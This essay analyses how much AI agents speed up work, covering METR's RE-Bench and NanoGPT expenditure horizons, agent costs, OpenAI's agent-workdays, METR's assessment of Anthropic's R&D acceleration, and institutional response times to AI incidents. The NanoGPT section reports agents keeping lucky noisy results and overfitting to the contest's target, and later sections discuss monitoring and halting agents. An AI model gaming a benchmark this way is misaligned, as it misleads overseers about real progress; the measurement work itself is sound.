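Neither Carlini nor Lin reports giving the same job to a single agent, so there is no measured speedup for these projects. They do show that large teams of agents can keep working on one program for weeks. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since writing the same function five times adds lines without making the program do more.

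### Copies that fail alike

Carlini found that the agents often wrote new code for things the program could already do, and he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Kim and colleagues reported a redundancy of 0.41 to 0.50 in their teams. They define redundancy in one place as the share of subtasks that more than one agent did, and in another as the similarity of the agents' outputs. Under the first definition, a team of four with a redundancy of 0.5 did 1.5 times the necessary work if two agents did each duplicated subtask, so it could finish at most 2.7 times as fast as one agent. If all four did each duplicated subtask, the team could finish at most 1.6 times as fast.

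Running several copies of an agent on the same task can save time if the copies make different mistakes, because the operator can take the first acceptable answer. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, trying one after another takes two attempts on average, while running many at once takes about as long as one attempt. The extra copies only halve the time in this example, and they save no time on tasks that the model always fails.

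Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share blind spots. The Linux bug that stopped all 16 of Carlini's agents is a clear example of copies getting stuck on the same problem, although their instructions and tests were also much the same.

Voting also catches fewer errors when copies make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy gives a wrong answer 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of 15 copies is wrong only about 0.4% of the time. If half of each copy's errors are ones that every copy makes, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, and adding more copies can't bring that below 10%. Someone has to find those errors later and redo the work that depended on them.

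Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. These figures are estimates, based on token use, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams failed tasks at only 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents.

Giving the agents different roles or models may reduce the errors they share. Carlini had one agent criticise the compiler's design and another improve its speed, and Cursor now chooses a model for each role. Neither reports how much this reduced shared errors.

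### Timing the critical path

You can estimate how much sooner a team would finish a particular job by listing its steps, how long each takes, and which other steps must be finished first. The table lists these for an imaginary job, moving a company's billing program to a new programming language.

| Step | Needs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A. Plan how to divide the work | nothing | 30 |
| B. Rewrite 40 modules | A | 20 each |
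| C. Build a new set of tests | A | 50 |
| D. Join the modules and run the tests | B and C | 60 |
| E. Fix what fails | D | 40 |
| F. Review by a person | E | 120 |

With one agent, the job takes 1,100 minutes, or a little over 18 hours. With enough agents to rewrite all the modules while another builds the tests, the critical path is A, C, D, E and F, which takes 300 minutes, so the speedup is 3.7. Amdahl's law gives an upper limit of 4.4 because it assumes that agents can divide everything outside the sequential steps into arbitrarily small pieces. The speedup here is lower because one agent has to build the tests by itself.

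Eleven agents would finish in 330 minutes, and 21 would finish in 300. In a team of 950, the other 929 agents would have nothing useful to do. Halving the review time would save an hour, twice as much as increasing the team from 11 agents to 21.

A log of when each step started and finished, and which results it used, shows the critical path of a completed run. To trace the path, an analyst starts with the last step, finds which of the results it needed arrived last, moves to the step that produced that result, and repeats until reaching the beginning. The path includes failed attempts and time spent waiting for servers and people. Its duration matters more than its number of steps, because a step can last two seconds or two hours. Comparing the run with a one-agent run judged by the same standard gives the actual speedup.

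The critical path can move when a step gets faster. If the company could build the tests in 15 minutes, rewriting the modules would become the slower branch, and 21 agents would finish the job in 290 minutes. Adding agents would then help again, and 41 could finish in 270 minutes, including 120 minutes for the review.

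## Comparing people and agents at equal time and equal cost

Making a program faster has no definite end, because there is nearly always another improvement to find, and much research and design work is similar. Researchers can't compare how long people and agents take to finish such work, as they could for moving a billing program to a new language, which ends when the tests pass and somebody approves the result. Instead, they give both the same budget of time or money and compare how far they get.

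A speed ratio compares how long a person and an agent take to reach the same result, so their final scores on the same budget are not enough to calculate it. Suppose that in eight hours a person makes a program 20% faster and an agent makes it 30% faster. The agent's gain is 1.5 times as large, but that does not mean it worked 1.5 times as fast. If it reached 20% after two hours, it was four times as fast up to that point. No ratio can be calculated for the 30% result, because the person never reached it. METR compared times to the same result to calculate the 1.8-fold speedup that people got from Fable 5. It assigned the AI models at random so that the better researchers could not all choose the better model.

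### Two hours, eight hours, 32 hours

RE-Bench, a test METR published in November 2024, contains the seven research-engineering tasks for which METR fixed the human time at eight hours. Each task starts from a working but mediocre solution to a machine-learning problem, and the score rises as the solution improves. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts and ran agents based on the leading models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

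| Total time for each side | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher than the best agents |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts. This speed helped the agents a lot in the first two hours, when the experts were probably still getting to know the problem. Over longer periods, the agents gained less with each extra hour, and their speed did not make up for these shrinking gains.

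For the longer time budgets, such as 32 hours, METR added together the time from separate human attempts and kept the best result. This probably underestimates what one person could achieve by working on the same task for four days. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR let the experts use language models, so the human scores also include some help from AI.

These results are now out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that current models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

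People and agents given the same amount of time may use different amounts of it. *1GC-7RC* (2026) set coding agents seven machine-learning tasks on a single graphics card. Most of the agents typically used all their time, but OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 stopped after about half of it on average, probably to save tokens. Its scores therefore reflect only about half the allotted time, and might have been higher had it been made to continue.

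Equal time can also mean very unequal spending. *ResearchGym* (2026) limited agents on research tasks to 12 hours and $10 of model use. At $120 an hour, a software engineer would cost $1,440 for the same 12 hours, and $10 would pay for five minutes of the engineer's time.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed comparing people and agents by money instead. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person make the same amount of progress. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the person does on larger ones. The measure assumes that agents run out of useful ideas sooner than people do. Once that stops being true for a problem, the curves of progress against spending never cross, and the agent has no expenditure horizon on that problem.

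METR tried this comparison on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR first estimated how much it costs people to make progress. Two leading contestants estimated that six of their records had taken about 140 hours in total and had improved the time by 9.8%, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, and raised those estimates because they were lower than the contestants' own. METR's final figure was about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

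It then ran six models on the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds, and spent up to $10,000 over five days on a single run. Experiments on the chips made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and the model's tokens made up the rest.

All six models seemed to make progress, but the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs. Training times vary a little by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will often keep a lucky one. The other four models had expenditure horizons of between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, people would have achieved an improvement of about 4% for $10,000.

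The horizons depend heavily on that rate.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $2,500 figure is probably too low, because METR's estimate of 1,650 hours for everyone's work on all 82 records excludes around 500 hours that one contestant spent over the year thinking about ideas and discussing them. An error in the other direction is that some of the agents' improvements were of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and rejected the rest, mostly because they were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target.

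### Why a second run adds less

If an agent can find a 1% improvement for $1,000, it might seem that $2,000 would buy 2%. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it often doesn't. They compare an agent to a short robot in an orchard. It picks the low apples quickly and cheaply, but can't reach the high ones however long it works. A person picks more slowly and can reach them all. The share of apples still on the tree is

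*λ*e^(−*r*_H *x*_H − *r*_A *x*_A) + (1 − *λ*)e^(−*r*_H *x*_H)

where *λ* is the share within the robot's reach, *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on the person and the robot, and *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick. The second is the high ones, which only the person can.

Suppose the robot can reach only the lowest 40% of the apples and picks half of those remaining with every $1,000 spent. The person can reach all the apples and picks half of those remaining with every $5,000 spent. The table shows the share of all the apples that each would pick alone.

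| Budget | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20% | 13% |
| $2,000 | 30% | 24% |
| $3,000 | 35% | 34% |
| $4,000 | 38% | 43% |
| $8,000 | 40% | 67% |

The robot's second $1,000 buys half as much as its first. Its expenditure horizon is about $3,200, but someone who can hire both should switch to the person once the next dollar would buy more from the person, which here is after about $1,400. With $8,000 to spend, switching at that point gets 70% of the apples, compared with 67% from the person alone.

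Running more agents at once would only use up the easy improvements sooner. A thousand agents looking for improvements to one program can therefore have very high throughput briefly and then achieve almost nothing until a better model raises *λ*.

The model also explains two results that seem to conflict. Agents match skilled people on METR's optimisation tasks, but in July they added little to the NanoGPT record. Contestants had spent two years improving that program, and at least one of the earlier records was AI-generated, so many of the easy improvements had already been made. METR's newer tests also include later AI models, which may be able to find harder improvements.

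A program that only its owner has worked on may have many easy improvements left. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on his own training program for about two days. The agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20 that Karpathy had not found himself. Together, these cut the training time by roughly 11%.

The orchard model leaves out the possibility that a person's discovery brings new improvements within an agent's reach, and nobody can measure *λ* in advance. The model's creators are also unsure how much work a run replaces. They put an agent's contribution to a well-studied problem, as of March 2026, at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

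### The cost of an acceptable result

For work that is either acceptable or not, cost can be calculated in much the same way as the net speed ratio. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *w*, and a program rejects the failures at no cost, then

cost per accepted result = *c*/*w* + *k*

where *k* is the cost of a person's final check. If a person has to check the failures too, the cost is (*c* + *k*)/*w*.

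A programmer fixes the example bug in an hour, while an agent fixes it in half of its attempts and writes 30,000 tokens per attempt. Carlini's compiler project gives a realistic 2026 price of about $143 per million output tokens, including the cost of input tokens, so each attempt costs about $4.30. The programmer's time costs $120 an hour, which makes the fix $120 and a 12-minute check $24.

| Who does the work | Cost per accepted fix | Fixes for $10,000 |
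|---|---|---|
| Programmer | $120 | 83 |
| Agent, with a person checking every attempt | $57 | 177 |
| Agent, with automatic tests and then a person checking | $33 | 307 |
| Agent, with automatic tests only | $9 | 1,163 |

Doubling the agent's output speed at the same price per token would deliver each fix a few minutes sooner, but the company could not afford any more fixes. Good automatic tests would nearly double the number it could afford.

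A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per fix. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply about $12 per million output tokens, which would reduce the cost of an attempt to 36 cents. With a person checking every attempt, each fix would then cost $49 instead of $57. But if the cheaper model succeeded only 40% of the time instead of 50%, each fix would cost $61, because people would spend more time checking failed attempts.

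Faster service saves time but costs more. In SemiAnalysis's tests, a GB300 chip that served each agent at 170 tokens per second instead of 78 produced only 13% as many tokens in total. If a provider passed on the whole cost, tokens would be 7.7 times as expensive and an attempt would cost $33. With a person checking every attempt, each accepted fix would cost $114, only slightly less than a fix by the programmer. The customer would get it about seven minutes sooner for an extra $57, or roughly $500 for each hour saved. That may be worth paying when a broken website is losing sales, but few people would pay it for routine maintenance. Providers with chips designed for speed may be able to charge much less.

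### Are agents getting more expensive per hour of work?

METR's time horizons measure the longest tasks that models can do, regardless of cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord raises the possibility that the newest models reach their longer horizons only at a cost so high that nobody would use them that way.

Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon divided by the length of that horizon. The horizon is measured by how long a person would take, so an agent that spends $20 on a task that would take a person two hours costs $10 an hour, even if the agent finishes in five minutes. He read the costs off METR's chart of time horizon against spending.

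| | Cheapest hourly cost | Hourly cost of longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | $120 | about the same |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |

GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the same as the engineer, on two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that the use of agents in practice would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He warned that the figures for OpenAI's models might be several times too high, because METR seemed to have estimated them from the prices of an older model, o1.

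A later reply to Ord used the cost of individual runs and came to the opposite conclusion. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of only $1.29. Ord's much higher figure comes from how the chart handles spending limits. METR gave each agent a limit per task and counted every run that exceeded it as a failure. Raising the limit lets an agent finish some four-hour tasks, which raises its overall horizon to, say, 1.6 hours. Ord's method then divides a limit high enough for a four-hour task by 1.6 hours, although most 1.6-hour tasks cost far less.

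By the reply's estimate, leading models completed tasks at their 50% horizons for about 3% of what a person would cost, and this share had not risen as models improved. When the analysis capped agents' spending at 1/32 of the human cost of each task, their horizons still doubled about every three months.

The 3% figure is probably too low for a budget, since it covers only successful runs, and agents tend to succeed at the cheaper tasks. At a 50% success rate, failures would at least double the figure if they cost as much as successes, and checking the work would add more. Even so, the reply's method is better for deciding whether to give an agent an ordinary task, because an employer can stop a run that is costing too much. Ord's chart is still useful for estimating the most a model can do. He defines the point where a model levels off, near the top of its range, as the point where spending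 10% more lengthens its horizon by only 1%.

### How price limits what people hand over

Failures make long tasks expensive for agents even when each attempt is cheap. *Agent economics* combines running costs with Ord's half-life model. A person's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task, while an agent's cost per success rises exponentially, because each half-life added to the task's length doubles the number of attempts the agent needs.

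If each attempt by an agent costs 3% of a person's wage for the same task, and recognising failures costs nothing, the agent is cheaper for tasks of up to about five half-lives, or five hours if the half-life is one hour. A tenfold fall in price would raise that limit to 8.4 hours, and doubling the half-life would raise it to ten. This is why *Agent economics* treats the half-life as the only number that matters much. But agents' success rates seem to fall more slowly on long tasks than the half-life model predicts. If so, price matters more than this calculation suggests.

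According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. That is a factor of at least 3.3 a year on average, though the fall varied widely between tasks. If a job costs $500 with an agent and $200 with a person, it makes sense to use the person unless the job is urgent, however fast the agent is. At a tenth of the price, the agent would cost $50.

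The effect is much smaller where tokens are a small part of the cost. A tenfold fall in token prices would reduce the cost of the bug fix from $57 to $49 if a person checked every attempt, but from about $9 to less than $1 if automatic tests were enough. Falling token prices therefore do most to expand the work that agents do without human review. In the NanoGPT runs, where experiments made up 70–90% of the cost, even free tokens would have saved only 10–30%.

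## From agent speed to the speed of organisations and institutions

In early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, even though the tools wrote code far faster than any person. METR recruited 16 open-source developers, had them do tasks from their own projects one at a time, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, a speed ratio of 0.84. The developers believed AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

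That result is out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models sped developers up substantially, though METR no longer considers the method reliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed those tasks up. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI would save 80% of the time on a quarter of them and 20% on the rest. The true saving is 35%, but if the developer keeps the first group out, the measured saving is only 20%.

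Many developers now also run agents on several tasks at once. A developer who runs three agents in parallel might finish three tasks in an hour, each of which would have taken an hour by hand. Their output has tripled, but timing each task separately shows no speedup.

### Estimates from records of ordinary work

Researchers can use records of ordinary work to estimate how much AI speeds people up without making anyone work without it. METR analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code in January 2026. GPT-5 read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to produce the parts that succeeded. METR then added up the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, counting a window only once if they were directing several agents. The estimated time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times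 the total time in these windows, depending on the person.

METR treats these ratios as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became. In the 34 cases METR checked, GPT-5's time estimates were usually longer than people's, and the two typically differed by a factor of two to three. Several staff members gave their own daily estimates of the speedup, all lower than METR's central figures. The method may also miss some of the time spent checking, since reading an agent's work for ten minutes without typing counts as no time.

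People also use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight contributions from one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If it was worth nothing, a ratio of 10 would fall to 5.3. It was probably worth something, but less than the work the person would have done by hand.

The ratios apply only to the part of the day spent with Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends the other four hours in meetings. The researcher then does 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, an overall speedup of 2.5 times, assuming the extra code is useful without any extra meetings. If each piece of work still needs its usual meetings, the researcher finishes what used to be eight hours of work in five, and the speedup is 1.6 times.

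The person with the highest ratio averaged about 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR can't tell whether running more agents caused the higher ratio, and some of the extra tasks may have had little value.

Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long each contribution by 41 core contributors would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of the contributors' working days produced work estimated to take at least 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% is based on only two days out of 101, but the share was also about 1% or less in the second half of 2025.

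For the median contribution, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates Epoch AI used are 2.5 times too long, a day credited with 24 hours of work contained 9.6 hours, which a person could work in a long day without AI. The rise over time is better evidence than the level, because the same models made the estimates for both years.

### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

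In September 2026 OpenAI published figures for its entire research organisation. By mid-August the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked.

The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures running time, not output. It comes to 24.8 hours per human workday, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, about what one agent would log by running day and night. The total includes subagents, so three agents running for a little over eight hours each would give the same figure. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, mistakenly described it as more than three days of "research output" for every day that researchers work. The phrase "agent-workdays of effort", which also appears in OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, makes this mistake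 easy.

The same running time can produce very different amounts of work.

| What the agent does | Running time | Agent-workdays | Time a person would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches a training run overnight | 10 hours | 1.25 | 30 minutes of looking at charts |
| Fixes ten bugs, at six minutes each | 1 hour | 0.125 | 10 hours |

In this example, an agent-workday of fixing bugs replaces 200 times as much human work as an agent-workday of monitoring. OpenAI says monitoring is one of the uses that grew notably between January and August. The figure can also move in the wrong direction. If OpenAI's agents did the same work twice as fast, it would fall from 3.1 to 1.55.

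OpenAI's spending figures show how unevenly its researchers use agents. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at the prices customers pay, about the cost of five hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

Harder work still needed people, who intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Those hours are OpenAI's estimate of how long a person would need, although Kahn's article gives them as the time the agents took. An agent with a raw speed ratio of 10 would finish such a task in 24 to 48 minutes, plus any time it spent waiting for the person.

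Other figures in the report are better measures of the organisation's pace. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them on average than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main technical support channels, and one support team stopped holding its regular help sessions. Needing less help from colleagues could matter more than faster coding, because a researcher who gets an answer from an agent in minutes doesn't lose an afternoon waiting for a reply.

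### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an attempt to measure the pace of a whole AI company. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half people full time, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI.

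METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased models raised METR's main estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

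METR's figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offers two explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the lower figure would understate its progress.

News coverage often left out what METR had measured. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A reader could take that to mean Anthropic releases models twice as often or finishes each project in half the time. METR found that the benchmark index rose about as much in one year as it would have in two at the old pace. Such an index has no natural unit of progress, so even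 this finding depends on how the index spaces its scores.

METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI would have added 80% of the old pace and other causes 20%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other AI developers move faster. METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without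 that conflict reviewed that member's work.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that number but gave a rather different impression.

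Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen steadily. In a November interview, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

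Both companies' findings could be right. The companies may use agents differently, and each measured progress with its own index. A speedup near 1.1, the bottom of METR's range, would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between successive models. The case that Anthropic has had a real speedup seems fairly strong, because METR saw more evidence than it could publish and most of its published estimates are well above 1, but the case that the speedup is exactly twofold is much weaker.

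### Why faster researchers help less than expected

A company whose researchers work ten times as fast does not make progress ten times as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling at Anthropic to estimate how much AI is speeding up its researchers. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

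Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose a third of the old rate of progress came from computing power and two thirds from algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 1/3 + 2.5 × 2/3 = 2. If each had contributed half, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast.

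Better algorithms also require computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same amount of compute, researchers have to work four times as fast to double the rate. The table shows what this implies when algorithms account for two thirds of progress.

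| Speed of researchers | Speed of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 7 |

Cotra estimates that researchers would need to be four to nine times as fast to double the overall pace at first, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. Cotra's rough estimate for sustaining the doubled pace is ten times, because the easiest ideas would run out sooner. Every researcher would have to do everything ten times as fast, including reading and thinking. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable work in an hour as one person.

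Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12, which is consistent with the estimate of ten. But METR's 2025 trial showed that people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. The estimate also depends heavily on the square root, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. If labour mattered more than experiment compute and its exponent were 0.7, researchers would need to be only 3.7 times as fast for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast.

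Computing power is therefore one bottleneck, and work that agents do badly is another. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, as Amdahl's law would predict. For the researcher with four hours of coding and four of meetings, coding four times as fast reduces the coding to one hour, from half the working time to a fifth. Even instant coding could then save only one more hour. At OpenAI, people still set priorities and judge results, and very little of what agents write is high-level planning.

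Safety can also limit the pace. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI progress to be "increasingly" held back by how confident companies are in their monitoring. Checking would then slow whole companies, as it already slows single tasks when a person has to review every result.

Any of these bottlenecks could change. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so it is hard to judge how much weight the finding deserves.

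### An hour against thirty days

An institution's speed also depends on more than how fast its staff work. Suppose a government agency has to decide whether a company may keep using an AI system. Its staff need ten hours to read the evidence and write the decision, but the whole process takes 30 days because the file waits in a queue, the company gets two weeks to comment, and the committee that must approve the decision meets once a month.

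Thirty days is 720 hours. An agent that works ten times as fast as the staff would do the ten hours of work in one hour, and so beats the agency by 720 to 1. That number combines three different things:

720 = 10 × 4.2 × 17.1

The factor of 10 is the agent's speed. The factor of 4.2 comes from the nights and weekends when the staff don't work. The factor of 17.1 comes from the staff working on this decision for only ten of the about 171 working hours in thirty days. These last two factors multiply to 72 and would be the same if the agent worked no faster than a person.

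The table shows how much various changes would help the agency.

| Change at the agency | Work | Waiting | Total | Agency's time divided by the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 710 hours | 720 hours | 720 |
| Staff work ten times as fast | 1 hour | 710 hours | 711 hours | 711 |
| Waiting falls by half | 10 hours | 355 hours | 365 hours | 365 |
| Staff work in shifts and officials approve at once | 10 hours | none | 10 hours | 10 |

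Giving the staff their own agents would save nine of the 720 hours, while changing the procedure could save almost all of them without any AI.

Some of the waiting has a purpose. The comment period lets the company correct mistakes in the evidence, and the committee may catch errors that the staff missed. If an agent took over the staff's work but still had to give the company two weeks to comment, it would take 337 hours and be only 2.1 times as fast as the agency. So 720 times is far too high an estimate of how much faster AI could do the agency's job.

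The 720-hour figure is more relevant to how much an agent could do before the agency stops it, since a system already in use keeps running during the comment period. In 30 days, an agent running nonstop at ten times human speed would do 7,200 hours' worth of human work, or about three and a half years of work for one person. This assumes that the agent always has something to do and nothing else holds it up.

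### How long real responses take

A response to an AI incident has three parts:

response time = time to notice + time to decide + time to act

Published figures usually cover only one or two of these. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is the time to act, and it excludes the time somebody takes to notice the problem and give the order.

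The bug-fixing agent from earlier takes 60 turns in about 15 minutes, so it would complete only about two more turns in 35 seconds. If a company had 200,000 agents running, they would run for a combined 1,900 hours more before they all stopped.

Suppose a monitoring program takes five minutes to detect a problem, the person on duty takes ten minutes to decide what to do, and the halt itself takes 35 seconds. The whole response takes 15 minutes and 35 seconds, and the agent has finished its bug fix by then. Making the halt instant would save less than 4% of that time, but letting the monitoring program trigger the halt would cut the response to under six minutes.

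OpenAI's shutdowns and pauses in 2026 took much longer from start to finish. On 20 July it shut down the service it used for training after discovering an incident, and later restored it with more restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It separately paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

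Response time has to be measured separately from the length of a pause. A company can stop training in a minute and then need two weeks to find out what happened and make the system safe to restart. A long pause may reflect a careful response. To work out the response time, an investigator would need to know when the incident began, when somebody noticed it, and when the shutdown took effect.

Researchers can also adapt to a restriction quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cybersecurity abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models used 59.2% less computing power in the following week, while other models used 17.2% more. That increase made up for about 85% of the fall, so the total barely changed.

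Legal deadlines for reporting incidents are measured in days. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours. The European Union's AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but only ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

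The table sets some of these times beside the number of 15-minute bug fixes that one agent could attempt one after another.

| Response | Longest or actual time | From | To | Agent runs in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's central halt | 35 seconds | halt order | end of the job's output | 0.04 |
| California, imminent danger | 24 hours | discovery | report | 96 |
| EU, critical infrastructure | 2 days | awareness | report | 192 |
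| California, other critical incidents | 15 days | discovery | report | 1,440 |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 85 days | start of work | publication | 8,160 |

The legal deadlines are for reporting to the authorities. A company can stop the system long before it sends the report, and the authorities may need weeks after receiving it to make a decision. The deadlines are also maximums, so they don't show how quickly companies usually report.

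Unlike the imaginary agency's decision, METR's 85-day assessment involved very little waiting. Two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks put in about 1,100 hours, and they could have worked only about 1,200 hours before publication. Faster work would have shortened the assessment considerably, although interviews would still have taken as long as people needed to talk, and Anthropic would still have needed time to decide what to redact.

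Assessments can also come too late to affect the models they cover. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published that view 113 days after that date.

For slow institutions, the pace of a whole company is a better comparison than the speed of one agent. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, its models improved as much during METR's 85 days as they once would have in 170. At that pace, a treaty that takes ten years would have to cover 20 years' worth of progress at the old rate. That is a serious problem, but the relevant factor is two rather than 720. It would grow if AI research kept accelerating.

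### Authority given in advance

An institution can act in seconds if it has decided beforehand what to do. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, except late in the day. Regulators and exchanges took years to work out such rules, but they don't have to meet when prices fall. A Target employee who stops a shoplifter also relies on decisions made in advance.

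For AI systems, this means agreeing in advance who or what may order a halt, on what evidence, and who may lift it. The imaginary agency could spend its 30 days on a rule for a whole class of incidents instead of on one case. When such an incident happened, the company's monitoring program could stop the system, and the agency could still take 30 days to review that decision while the agent was not running.

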